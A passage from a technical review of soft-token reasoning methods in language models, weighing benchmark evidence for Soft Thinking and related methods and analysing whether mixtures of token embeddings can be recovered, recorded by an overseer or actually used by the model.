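| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.22 | 76.27 | 78.04 | 81.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B-IT | 58.13 | 81.85 | 70.21 | 86.76 |

Soft Thinking beats sampling on both Qwen models, which counts against the idea that it always hurts. But the entire gain comes from the two easiest benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and MATH500. On the other four, Soft Thinking is slightly behind on average for both models. Ordinary sampling with Qwen3.5-4B solved only 85.44% of GSM8K, while the older QwQ-32B solved over 96% in the original Soft Thinking tests. Some of the Qwen runs may have failed because they never finished, a problem that the early stopping included in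 the Soft Thinking baseline could reduce. Greedy decoding may have had the same problem, since Gemma scored 18.69% with it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option graduate-level science questions on which guessing would average 25%.

Other groups' baselines can also put Soft Thinking at a disadvantage. *ThinkRouter* (2026), which switches between soft and ordinary tokens according to the model's confidence, ran Soft Thinking's official code without tuning it, describing tuning as unnecessary for its comparison. That is reasonable for isolating the effect of switching, but a poor test of how well Soft Thinking can do. The original paper tuned the method on the same benchmarks it reported, so a fair figure may lie between the two papers' results.

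### Randomness or softness?

The Gumbel-Softmax version, which adds random noise before mixing, beat ordinary sampling on all three models that Wu and colleagues tested. Its top-1 tokens are as random as those of ordinary sampling, so the difference between the two is the other words in the mixture, and the improvement over sampling measures the benefit of including them. Comparing plain Soft Thinking with sampling measures the harm from losing the randomness, together with anything else that goes wrong with plain mixtures.

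With the corrected averages, sampling beats plain Soft Thinking by 7.0, 2.3 and 3.8 points, and Gumbel-Softmax beats sampling by 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. So most of Gumbel-Softmax's improvement over plain Soft Thinking only restores the performance that ordinary sampling already had. The Dirichlet results are consistent with this, since they come within a point of sampling on every model without clearly beating it.

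Even the remaining gain of about one point is uncertain. Wu and colleagues tried seven Gumbel-Softmax temperatures and kept one that worked well, but left sampling at its standard setting. On the three benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem, the average gain over sampling is 0.9 points. For QwQ-32B, half of the overall gain comes from ten more correct answers on GPQA Diamond. Three papers report different ordinary scores for QwQ-32B on that benchmark (64.17%, 62.63% and 58.08%), perhaps because they prompted it differently.

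Lost randomness also can't fully explain why plain Soft Thinking does badly. Greedy decoding has no randomness either, yet QwQ-32B scored slightly higher with it than with sampling, and 2.6 points higher than with plain Soft Thinking. The mixtures themselves seem to hurt that model. They might cause the repetition that Cold Stop is supposed to catch, in which case noise could help by breaking up the loops.

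Soft tokens may help when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Wu and colleagues counted how many MATH500 problems a model solved at least once in up to 32 tries. Their randomized soft tokens beat ordinary sampling for all the Qwen2.5 base models they tried, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The extra words in each mixture may make the attempts more varied, even if they do little for the average attempt.

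### Small amounts of mixing

Mixture of Inputs, which gives almost all the weight to the sampled word, has better support than Soft Thinking. Zhuang and colleagues report an average gain of 1.8 points across four models and four tasks. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 cases and fell by 0.23 points in the other, though they write that it rose in all 16.

For two of the tasks, AIME problems and an arithmetic puzzle called Count Down 4, they searched over settings and reported the best result. The search covered 72 combinations for Mixture of Inputs, which has an additional setting, $\beta$, and 12 for ordinary sampling. The gains average 2.3 points on these tasks and 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, where all runs used one fixed setting.

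In an additional test, Zhuang and colleagues tuned both methods on AIME and Count Down 4, then tested them with the same settings on the other two tasks. Mixture of Inputs won all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.2 points. Some of these wins amount to about two questions out of 198, but their consistency makes this the best evidence that feeding back a mixture helps at all. Mixture of Inputs slows output by only about 4%.

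The unsampled words make up only a few percent of the input, so it is unclear why including them improves reasoning. Count Down 4 showed the largest gains, and it did better with $\beta$ above 1, which gives those words even less weight. They may help because they carry useful alternatives, or any slight disturbance may help, for example by keeping the model from getting stuck on one approach. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test a blend with a few percent of unrelated words. If unrelated words worked just as well, the meanings of the extra words in the list would not be informative.

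CoTS reports much larger gains over sampling, between 4.9 and 5.9 points. However, most of the evidence comes from a single random seed, and three sets of thirty AIME problems make up half of each average. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemma runs with four seeds, and the AIME average stayed between 81.11% and 83.33%, compared with 75.56% for sampling on one seed. That looks like a real difference, but the baseline needs the same repetition. The Qwen3.5-9B average also varied between 79.24% and 81.48%, with no clear trend, as the number of words in the mixture changed from 2 to 13. That range is as large as most of the gains in this literature, and the paper's main result uses the best-scoring setting.

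Keeping a sampled word in the input isn't enough by itself to explain these results. With the mixing weight fixed at about 4%, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 78.97%, still 2.7 points above sampling. Yu and colleagues also let the mixture replace the sampled word completely when the choice between words was close, but this extra softness didn't help, and the average was about the same at 78.51%.

### Shorter reasoning

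The token savings have held up better than the accuracy gains. In the rerun by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, Soft Thinking with Cold Stop used up to 12% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 7% fewer on MATH500, with slightly lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute their own savings to the richer information in each soft token, which they argue lets the model reason in fewer steps.

The reported token savings are hard to interpret because they are averaged over correct answers only, and each method solves a different set of problems. A method that fails on the hard problems, which take the most tokens, will look efficient. Without Cold Stop, Soft Thinking averaged 9,457 tokens per correct answer on AIME 2024, 22% fewer than ordinary reasoning, but it solved fewer problems. With Cold Stop it solved more, and its average for correct answers rose to 10,627, even though its average over all answers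 fell from 12,991 to 11,445.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the shortening in the rerun. On MATH500, mixtures of ten words shortened the reasoning by 2.4% without Cold Stop and 6.2% with it. Greedy decoding can also shorten reasoning without any mixing. In the original coding tests, it used fewer tokens than Soft Thinking on all three models, but it also solved fewer problems.

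## Can the words and weights be recovered from the vector the model receives?

Claims that soft tokens are readable rest on the list of words and weights, but the model receives only a weighted average of the words' embeddings. Wu and colleagues call the list the "soft token" and the averaged vector the "soft input". The software computes the vector from the list, but recovering the list from the vector is harder because several lists can have the same average.

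The list of word weights is much longer than the vector the model receives. For QwQ-32B, the configuration file of a compressed copy on Hugging Face gives a vocabulary of 152,064 entries and embeddings of 5,120 numbers. A list over the whole vocabulary has 152,063 free weights, because the last one follows from the others. Averaging the embeddings with these weights produces a vector of 5,120 numbers. So Zhang and colleagues' claim that a concept token retains the original distribution is true at most of the list, and doesn't automatically carry over to the vector.

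### Two lists, one vector

In the toy example, "add", "multiply" and "divide" have the embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. Suppose a fourth word, "subtract", has the embedding $(0,-1)$. The four words are now the corners of a square, and an equal mixture of either opposite pair, "add" and "divide" or "multiply" and "subtract", is the centre, $(0,0)$. The model therefore receives the same vector from two mixtures that have no word in common.

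The same thing happens without perfect ties. The first list from the word problem, 50% "add", 30% "multiply" and 20% "divide", gives the vector $(0.3, 0.3)$. So does 30% "add", 50% "multiply" and 20% "subtract", even though its top-1 token is "multiply" rather than "add". Any weighted average of these two lists also gives this vector, so infinitely many lists produce it.

With only three of the words, each vector would have a single list, because a point in a triangle has only one set of weights. A fourth word makes other lists possible, because three points is the limit in a plane. In 5,120 dimensions the limit is 5,121 points, and QwQ-32B has about thirty times as many tokens. Since a softmax gives every token at least a little probability, an unfiltered list always has infinitely many alternatives. By Carathéodory's theorem, at least one of them uses no more than 5,121 tokens.

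The alternatives may look much like the original, though. If "add" has 99% of the weight, another list could give it 50% only if the other words in that list averaged to almost exactly the embedding of "add". Mixtures dominated by one word are common in practice. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.18 for the mixture weights in QwQ-32B, slightly less than that of a two-word list split 95 to 5. The standard deviation was 0.34, so many steps probably had nearly all the weight on one word, while a minority had a real mixture.

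### Why short lists rarely coincide

Soft Thinking mixes only the *n* most probable tokens, with $n = 15$ for QwQ-32B, and this makes a large difference. Suppose two different lists, $w$ and $v$, each have at most $n$ words and give the same vector. Then

$$\sum_k w_k e_k = \sum_k v_k e_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = \sum_k v_k = 1,$$

$$\text{so, with } c_k = w_k - v_k, \qquad \sum_k c_k e_k = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k c_k = 0,$$

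$$\text{where at least one and at most } 2n \text{ of the } c_k \text{ are not zero.}$$

The last two lines are the definition of affine dependence, meaning the points fit into fewer dimensions than that many points usually need. Three points on a line are affinely dependent, and so are four in a plane. Two lists of at most $n$ words can therefore produce the same vector only if some $2n$ embeddings are affinely dependent.

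In the square, $n = 2$ and the four points lie in a plane, so two different lists can give the same vector. With $n = 15$, two lists involve thirty embeddings. Thirty points normally span 29 dimensions, and the embedding space has 5,120. For the lists to coincide, their thirty embeddings would have to fit into 28 dimensions. If the embeddings were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of this would be exactly zero for any choice of thirty tokens, and therefore also zero across all of the around $10^{123}$ possible choices from the vocabulary.

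The same result is well known in sparse optimization, the study of solutions with few non-zero entries. It depends on the spark of a matrix, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that every vector can be written in at most one way as a combination of $k$ or fewer columns if and only if the spark is greater than $2k$. Appending a 1 to every embedding applies this to mixtures, because it builds in the rule that the weights sum to one. Each column then has 5,121 entries for QwQ-32B. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) describes the best case, in which any set of as many columns as there are rows is independent, and the spark is one more than the number of rows. For QwQ-32B the spark would then be 5,122, so no two different mixtures of up to 2,560 words each would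 give the same vector.

For mixtures the theorem holds in only one direction, because weights can't be negative. If "subtract" lay inside the triangle formed by the other three words, the four embeddings would still be dependent, but no two different mixtures of two of these words would give the same vector.

Trained embeddings aren't random, so the best case may not hold exactly. If two tokens had identical embeddings, we couldn't tell from the vector which one was in the mixture. This is most likely for tokens that hardly ever occurred in training, which should rarely reach the top 15. Rounding also limits recovery. The configuration file specifies a 16-bit number format, which keeps about three significant digits, so a word with 0.01% of the weight would usually change a coordinate by less than the rounding error. This matters mainly for methods that average over the whole vocabulary,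 such as CIPHER, because the filters in Soft Thinking remove such words.

Even if only one list of words matches the vector, it can't be found by trying every list, because there are about $4 \times 10^{65}$ ways to choose fifteen words. Standard algorithms avoid this search by adding one word at a time or by solving an easier, related problem, but their guarantees depend on how well separated the embeddings are.

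### Recording the list

An overseer who runs the model can avoid this recovery by saving the list of tokens and weights before the software averages their embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' code already has the top tokens and their probabilities at every step, because it uses them to build the next input. Storing fifteen tokens takes 90 bytes, with four bytes for each token's number and two for its weight. QwQ-32B averaged 10,627 steps per correct answer on AIME 2024, so the complete record of one such answer would be just under a megabyte.

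Recovering the words and weights matters only to someone who has the vector but no saved record of what went into it. In a CIPHER debate, for example, the models send each other vectors, so an overseer of the receiving model would depend on the sender's operator to pass on the weights. A record also can't be read as text if the mixture isn't made of words. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) replaces the vocabulary with 12,000 to 24,000 learned entries during reasoning. The weights on those entries would be just as easy to save, but the entries don't correspond to words.

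The record can also be more detailed than the input. Suppose one run saves the list led by "add" and another, on a differently worded problem, saves the one led by "multiply", and both lists give the vector $(0.3, 0.3)$. The layers receive the same numbers for the soft token in both runs, so the difference between the lists can't affect anything through the input, even though a reader would probably predict an addition in the first run and a multiplication in the second.

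The list of words and weights may still reveal something about what the model had computed, even if that information doesn't reach the next step through the soft token. Without added noise, the same model with exactly the same earlier context would produce the same list, so two different lists must come from different computations at earlier positions. Later positions can use the stored results of those computations through attention.

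With fifteen words, two different lists are so unlikely to produce exactly the same vector that an overseer can ignore the possibility. Lists that produce nearly the same vector are a more practical concern, and experiments are needed to determine whether the model responds to such small differences.

### The argument in SofT-GRPO

*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) raises non-uniqueness as an objection to the training method in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025). That method adds random noise to the averaged vector because reinforcement learning needs some randomness for the model to try different things. Training then makes the noisy vectors that led to correct answers more likely.

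Zheng and colleagues point out that the embedding map, which turns weights into a vector, can't be inverted because the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions. Some changes to the weights leave the vector unchanged, and two lists of weights that differ by such a change explain any noisy vector equally well. They conclude that it is impossible to determine during training which token probabilities should get credit for a correct answer.

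The mathematics is right for the full vocabulary. It proves that different lists of words and weights can give the same vector, but it does not show that a model ever produces two such lists. It is also unclear why non-uniqueness would harm training, since lists with the same vector lead to the same behaviour and so receive the same reward, leaving no credit to divide between them.

For short lists of words, Zheng and colleagues allow that the embeddings may be independent, but they object that the noise almost always moves the vector to a point that no mixture of so few words can produce. This objection doesn't apply to plain Soft Thinking, which adds no noise.

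Independence of the chosen words is also a weaker condition than the one in the derivation above. It lets a reader calculate the weights if they know which words are in the list. Any three corners of the square are independent in this sense, but $(0.3, 0.3)$ can still be produced from two different three-word lists. If the reader doesn't know the words, the condition has to hold for $2n$ embeddings.

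SofT-GRPO adds the noise earlier, to the logarithms of the token probabilities, and saves the noisy scores for training. These saved scores are in effect the kind of record an overseer could keep.

### The softmax bottleneck

So far, the list could be any set of weights. A model can't actually produce every list, because it computes all 152,064 probabilities from one hidden state $h$ of 5,120 numbers. If $u_k$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $k$, then

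$$\log p_k = u_k \cdot h - A(h), \qquad A(h) = \log \sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot h).$$

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies how this limit affects language models. The true log probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The table's rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A model with $d$-dimensional hidden states can produce only tables of rank $d + 1$ or less. If the true table has a higher rank, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however good its other layers are.

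Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language needs a higher rank, but they couldn't prove it. When they replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a standard text dataset fell from 51.1 to 47.69. Their models had hidden states of a few hundred numbers, so the limit was much tighter than for QwQ-32B.

The limit can make a list easier to recover. Suppose the toy model also uses the corners of the square as its unembedding vectors. With $h = (h_1, h_2)$, the scores of "add", "multiply", "divide" and "subtract" are $h_1$, $h_2$, $-h_1$ and $-h_2$. The scores of each opposite pair add up to zero, so the probabilities always satisfy

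$$p_{\text{add}}\; p_{\text{divide}} = p_{\text{multiply}}\; p_{\text{subtract}}.$$

The model can't produce an even split between "add" and "divide", because the left side of this rule would be 0.25 and the right side zero. An even split between "multiply" and "subtract" also breaks the rule. The only list the model can produce at the centre of the square is 25% for each word. At $(0.3, 0.3)$, the only possible list is 40% "add", 40% "multiply" and 10% for each of the others.

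Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that, if $A$ is strictly convex, the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors determines $h$ and therefore the whole distribution. $A$ is strictly convex unless all those vectors fit into fewer than $d$ dimensions. In a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the average is the unfiltered soft token $\tilde{e}$. To recover the words and weights, one finds the $h$ that maximizes $h \cdot \tilde{e} - A(h)$ and applies the softmax. This function has a single peak, so one can find $h$ without searching through combinations of words.

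Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B doesn't meet these conditions. The model's configuration file shows that it has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The filters also set most probabilities to exactly zero, which a softmax never does. (Changing the temperature doesn't violate the conditions, because it only rescales $h$.) For this model, the argument that the list can be recovered depends on the list being short.

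The bottleneck also limits what the list can reveal about the model's alternatives. Two words with nearly the same unembedding vector always get nearly the same probability, so finding both in a list is hardly more informative than finding one. Some combinations can't appear at the top. For example, the toy model can never rank "add" and "divide" first and second unless all four words tie, even if those are the two operations it has to choose between.

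## Does the model use the whole mixture or only its most probable word?

Suppose a model receives a soft token made of 60% "add" and 40% "multiply". Its layers could develop both continuations in those proportions, as parallel exploration requires, or respond only to "add". They could also combine the two words in another way, such as by making continuations that fit both more likely.

### The path-summation argument

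The best theoretical case for parallel exploration is the full version of the argument by Zhang and colleagues that one soft run can stand in for many written chains. If $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are the tokens of a written chain, the probability that ordinary reasoning on question $q$ ends in answer $a$ is a sum over every chain the model could write:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{t_1}P(t_1\mid q)\sum_{t_2}P(t_2\mid q,t_1)\cdots\sum_{t_m}P(t_m\mid q,t_1,\dots,t_{m-1})\,P(a\mid q,t_1,\dots,t_m).$$

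With 100,000 tokens to choose from, ten steps already give $10^{50}$ chains, so nobody can compute this sum directly.

The derivation begins with the first token and treats each possible $t_1$ as a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. The average of these lists, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is the next-token distribution itself, or in other words the soft token $s_1$. Zhang and colleagues then move the average inside the model:

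$$\sum_{t_1}P(t_1\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,t_1)\;\approx\;P\Big(a\,\Big|\,q,\;\sum_{t_1}P(t_1\mid q)\,t_1\Big)=P(a\mid q,s_1).$$

The next line repeats this for the second token, with $s_1$ now in the context:

$$P(a\mid q,s_1)=\sum_{t_2}P(t_2\mid q,s_1)\,P(a\mid q,s_1,t_2)\;\approx\;P(a\mid q,s_1,s_2).$$

After $m$ repetitions, no sums are left, and $P(a\mid q)\approx P(a\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_m)$.

The argument depends on how accurate the first approximation is. It is exact if the model responds linearly, which Superposed Decoding also assumes. Zhang and colleagues justify it as a linear approximation around the average, but they neither bound nor measure the error. Linear approximations are usually accurate for small changes, but going from a mixture to a single word is a large change.

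Linear responses at each step wouldn't be enough either, because a soft run, unlike Superposed Decoding, doesn't record which words belong together. Suppose "add" and "multiply" are equally likely, "to" always follows "add", and "by" always follows "multiply". The exact sum contains two chains, "add to" and "multiply by", each with probability one half. In the soft run, $s_1$ is half "add" and half "multiply", and $s_2$ is half "to" and half "by". A model that responded linearly to both positions would give a quarter of the weight to each of the four combinations, including "add by" and "multiply to". This problem doesn't appear in the derivation because $P(a\mid q,t_1)$ already includes all the later steps. The first token affects both the second token and the answer, and the product of two linear responses isn't linear.

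*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem in models that fill in several blanks at once. If the two possible answers are "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars", a model that chooses each word separately can produce "Harry Wars".

### How the softmax distorts a mixture

Even perfectly linear layers would not preserve a mixture, as Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, shows. Suppose the final hidden state for the 60/40 mixture is exactly the weighted average of the hidden states for "add" and "multiply". The unembedding matrix is linear, so the token scores are weighted averages too. The softmax isn't linear, and averaging the scores before it has the same effect as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

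$$P(y\mid \text{mixture})\;\propto\;P(y\mid\text{add})^{0.6}\;P(y\mid\text{multiply})^{0.4}.$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, whereas path summation needs an ordinary weighted average. The table shows the difference for three possible next words, with made-up probabilities.

| Next word | After "add" | After "multiply" | Needed for path summation | Result of averaging the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
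| "to" | 90% | 1% | 54.4% | 49.7% |
| "by" | 1% | 90% | 36.6% | 20.2% |
| "both" | 9% | 9% | 9.0% | 30.1% |

"By" has just over half the probability it should have, because its probability after "add" is only 1% and a geometric mean is low whenever one of its values is very low. The probability of "both" more than triples because it isn't very low after either word.

The next soft token then inherits the error. Between "to" and "by" alone, the original 60/40 split has become 71/29. If the next two branches disagree just as strongly, the leading share rises to 87% and then to 97%. Backour describes this feedback with the equation

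$$u_{t+1}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{b_t+L_t\,u_t}{2}\right),$$

where $u_t$ is the leading word's weight minus the other word's. $L_t$ is half the difference between the two branches' log-odds, so it measures how strongly they disagree about what comes next. $b_t$ is half the sum of those log-odds, which is a lean that both branches share. In the example, $L=\ln 90\approx 4.5$ and $b=0$.

When $b$ is zero, the behaviour changes at $L=2$, where each branch prefers its own continuation by about 7.4 to 1. Above that value, any small lead grows until one word has nearly all the weight. Below it, every mixture drifts towards an even split, so the list still contains both words but soon stops showing which one was ahead. With $L=1$, for example, a 60/40 mixture becomes 55/45 and then 52/48.

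Backour measured $L$ and $b$ in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B over 50 steps. Each model processed every branch as ordinary text, and only the final scores were averaged, so any collapse had to come from the softmax and the feedback. $L$ was mostly above 2, and $b$ was much smaller. Mixtures that began just above and just below an even split ended at opposite words. Soft Thinking's usual temperature of 0.6 should make this worse. It raises $L$ by two thirds, so amplification would start at a measured $L$ of only 1.2.

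Kawamura and colleagues gave soft tokens to four diffusion language models without retraining them, and compared their predictions with an ordinary average and a geometric one. The geometric average was closer for all four models. For LLaDA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.04 from the geometric average and 0.21 from the ordinary one. They suggest this is useful because a candidate that fits badly with the others loses probability, which makes the model less likely to write something like "Harry Wars".

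If reasoning models behave the same way, a list with 60% "add" and 40% "multiply" would mean something closer to "whatever suits both" than "one or the other". But the result may not carry over to Soft Thinking, because diffusion models read text in both directions and their soft tokens include the embedding of a blank.

### What happens to the second word in QwQ-32B

Wu and colleagues give an example from a competition problem about the residents of a town. After "Okay," the model's soft token is 56% "so" and 44% "let". If the model responded linearly to the mixture, "me" and "'s", the likely words after "let", could together get up to 44% of the next token's probability. Each gets less than one part in a million. "I", which fits "so" but not "let", gets 90%.

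To see whether this is typical, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 and 2025. At the steps with a real mixture, they ran the model separately with the soft token, its most probable word and its second most probable word. The soft token's predictions were nearly always close to those from the most probable word, with Jensen–Shannon divergences concentrated around zero. Their divergence from the second word's predictions was often close to the maximum of 0.69.

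Whether this result is decisive depends on how even the mixtures were. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.18 for this model, which corresponds to two words at 95.5% and 4.5%. With that mixture, even a model that used both words in exactly the right proportions would produce output close to that for the leading word alone and far from that for the second. The table gives the divergences for a perfectly linear model, assuming that the two words have no continuations in common. A model that used only the leading word would have a divergence of 0 from the leading word and 0.69 from the second in every row.

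| Weights | Divergence from the leading word alone | Divergence from the second word alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95.5% and 4.5% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.16 | 0.27 |

Only the more even mixtures can distinguish between the two explanations. Wu and colleagues plot the divergences against entropy and describe the overall pattern, but they don't give an average for the steps where the mixture is evenly split.

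Wu and colleagues next tested this directly, using steps where the two most probable words led to clearly different predictions. They set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand, applied the logit lens at each layer, and counted how many of the top five tokens from a run with each word alone appeared in the top ten from the run with the mixture. In the first two or three layers, the overlap grew for both words. After that, the overlap with the most probable word kept rising until it was complete, while the overlap with the second word shrank but didn't reach zero. They attribute the remaining overlap to tokens that are likely after either word.

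This is the best evidence that QwQ-32B discards the second word, since 40% is a large weight. But a token that falls from tenth place to eleventh drops out of the count even if its probability hardly changes.

The model already gave the word with the 0.6 weight a higher probability than the other word, so the context and the weights both favored it. Giving the less likely word the 0.6 weight would have shown which matters more. The distinction matters in the Gumbel-Softmax version, where noise can give the largest weight to a word with a low probability, but not in plain Soft Thinking, where the weights come from the model's own probabilities.

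### Replacing one soft token with one word

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reasoned that if a model kept several candidates open, the predictions read from its intermediate layers should be more uncertain with soft tokens than with ordinary ones. They ran QwQ-32B with each kind of token and applied the logit lens at five of its 64 layers, once every 50 steps. The average entropy was practically identical in both cases. It was high in the early and middle layers and fell almost to zero at the last.

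The two runs could have contained different text, so another test replaced a single soft token with its top-1 token once every 50 steps of a Soft Thinking run, leaving everything before it unchanged. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The KL divergence between the logit-lens distributions was around 0.0001 in the middle layers and at most about 0.1 anywhere.

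A similarity of 0.996 does not by itself show that the model ignores the other words, because peaked mixtures would produce high values in any network. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, a 95.5/4.5 mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the leading one before the first layer. But the average entropy would also be 0.18 if about a quarter of the steps were 60/40 mixtures and the rest were single words, and a linear network would then average a similarity of about 0.955. The measured value is higher, which could be a sign of collapse, or could mean that hidden states at the same position are similar whichever word the model reads there. Running the test with the second word, as Wu and colleagues did, would have settled this. The only baseline for the KL divergence is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which is very easy to beat.

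The KL results also show that the logit lens misses some of the difference between the two runs. In QwQ-32B, the divergence is smallest in the middle layers and larger again at the last one. Only one input differs between the runs, so any difference at the end must have passed through the middle layers at that position, in a form that barely affects the projection onto the vocabulary. Any search for superposition through the vocabulary has this weakness, because a hidden state could carry a second line of reasoning without yet favouring any words from it.

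Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested mixtures that gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight. Middle-layer representations still looked almost the same as those for the most probable word alone. This is surprising because an equal mixture doesn't favor any word. The preference may come from the earlier context, which had already made one of the words the most likely.

But the results for equally weighted words are hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. QwQ-32B still solved 94% of MATH500 when its three leading words had equal weights, which fits the idea that it recovers the right word from context. With five words, it solved less than 10% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the network reduced ten or fifteen equally weighted words to the leading one, using five should have done little harm. Some of the difference between the inputs must have strongly affected accuracy without showing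 up in the middle layers.

The paper also describes its sample inconsistently. According to the captions, the main curves cover 500 problems, but the appendix attributes the same curves to five selected problems, only two of them from MATH500. Results for the full datasets, also in the appendix, show the same general pattern, including for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. However, each probed run stopped after 2,048 tokens, while QwQ-32B's soft runs on AIME 2024 averaged around 12,000, so on the harder problems the probes covered roughly the first sixth of the reasoning.

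### Mixtures with an obvious right answer

Backour's main experiment avoids the problem of peaked weights by choosing the words and their weights. It blends three words with well-known colours, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", into one vector that is half the first word and a quarter each of the other two. The vector fills a blank in a question about colour, which the model has to answer in one word. If the model used the words in proportion, it would give red a probability of 50%, and green and blue 25% each. Averaged over six sets of words and ten phrasings, it gave red 99.5%.

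The softmax alone probably can't explain a figure that high. If each word alone produced its own colour with 99% probability and the other two with 0.5% each, averaging the scores would raise the probability of red from about 50% to about 65%. Unless the 99% figure was actually much closer to 100%, the layers must also have suppressed the other words.

The answer comes after the blank, so this test measures what later positions can retrieve from the mixture, and it needs no logit lens. But it uses arbitrary combinations of words in short questions and suppresses the model's reasoning before the answer, so the conditions differ from those of a soft token in the middle of a long calculation.

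In a larger test, Backour used 1,000 questions with two words each, such as "granite" and "cotton" in a question about hardness. For each mixture, Backour measured how far its hidden state lies along the line between the hidden states for the two words alone. If the layers preserve the mixture, a weight of 30% on one word puts the state 30% of the way toward that word. A score of 1 means this holds for every weight, and a score of 0 means the state jumps from one word to the other at the halfway point. The table shows final-layer scores for five of the eight models, next to the average for five copies of each network with random parameters.

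| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The largest models come close to switching abruptly between the words. If the trend holds, the large models used in most Soft Thinking studies would be the least able to use a mixture. The architecture itself causes some of the distortion, since networks with random weights also show it.

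### Pretraining as the cause of collapse

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining rewards a model for choosing one word. Every position in the training text contains exactly one token, and the model does better if it can tell similar tokens apart. Nothing in training rewards it for representing two at once. When a model trained this way later receives a blend, it pushes the blend towards the nearest single word. Wu and colleagues also blame next-token training, together with the transformer architecture.

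Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-1B, a small model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions and measured the entropy of the prediction at the final layer. In the finished model, entropy fell sharply in the last layers regardless of how many tokens were mixed. Entropy stayed near its maximum when the model had random weights, and it declined gradually over the course of training.

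The gradual decline links the effect to training, but entropy is a poor measure of whether the model still uses the whole mixture. A model with random weights gives nearly uniform predictions after any input, so its entropy would be near the maximum for a single word too. Training lowers that entropy whether or not the model stops using the whole mixture. The experiment would need the same curve for ordinary tokens to show that entropy falls further for mixtures. Backour's score is better evidence because it compares the network's response to each mixture with its responses to the separate words, and it falls with training in all eight models. It doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

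Next-token pretraining can't be the whole explanation, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues themselves conclude, because small models that learned first from written solutions and then from latent reasoning still kept several candidates open.

### The greedy loop, and drifting out of it

If the most probable word in each mixture decides the next distribution, a Soft Thinking run should follow much the same path as greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues call this the "Greedy Pitfall". To test for it, they joined the most probable token from each step of a Soft Thinking run into a text and compared it with the greedy text for the same problem. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The Soft Thinking text was much closer to the greedy text than ordinary sampled text was.

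The two texts weren't identical, though, and they became less similar as Wu and colleagues compared longer stretches, up to 1,024 tokens. If QwQ-32B ignored everything but the most probable word, the texts would never diverge. Wu and colleagues accept this, and write that the extra information in a soft token sometimes sends the reasoning down a branch it would not have taken with the most probable word alone.

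Tests of single steps can easily miss such an effect. Suppose the other words change the most probable next token at one step in 500. This would barely affect averages over a million steps, yet only about 13% of runs would still match greedy decoding after 1,024 steps. A run of 10,000 steps would contain about twenty such changes, and any of them could lead to a different approach to the problem. The replacement test is also limited because it changes only the current token. The model processes earlier positions as soft tokens in both versions, so anything it had accumulated from them would cancel out.

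Some of the drift may come from rounding rather than from the mixtures. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference between machines or software can change which one is chosen, so even two greedy runs can diverge. Wu and colleagues don't compare greedy runs from different software, which would show how much drift to expect without mixtures. The mixtures probably have some effect, though, because greedy decoding and plain Soft Thinking scored differently on many benchmarks.

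Superposed Decoding, by Shen and colleagues, is another reason for doubt because it gets several usable drafts from one averaged input. But the published examples are weaker evidence of parallel reasoning. Three drafts of a sentence about the Titanic differ only in whether the ship "struck" or "hit" an iceberg and whether the next word is "and" or "on", so the same continuation suits all of them. Quality also drops quickly after the first draft. Average perplexity, measured with a larger model, was 5.0 for the first draft, 8.0 for the second and 10.1 for the third, compared with 3.8 for greedy decoding.

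*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. It reports that in pretrained models, a vector halfway between two embeddings has its own meaning, distinct from both tokens. Backour's colour test suggests the opposite for words with conflicting answers, but both findings can be right, because a blend of related words might behave differently from a blend of "blood" and "sky". Backour's hidden-state score also measures only along the line between the two single-word states, so it would miss a new meaning that moved the state off that line.

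### What this means for a reader

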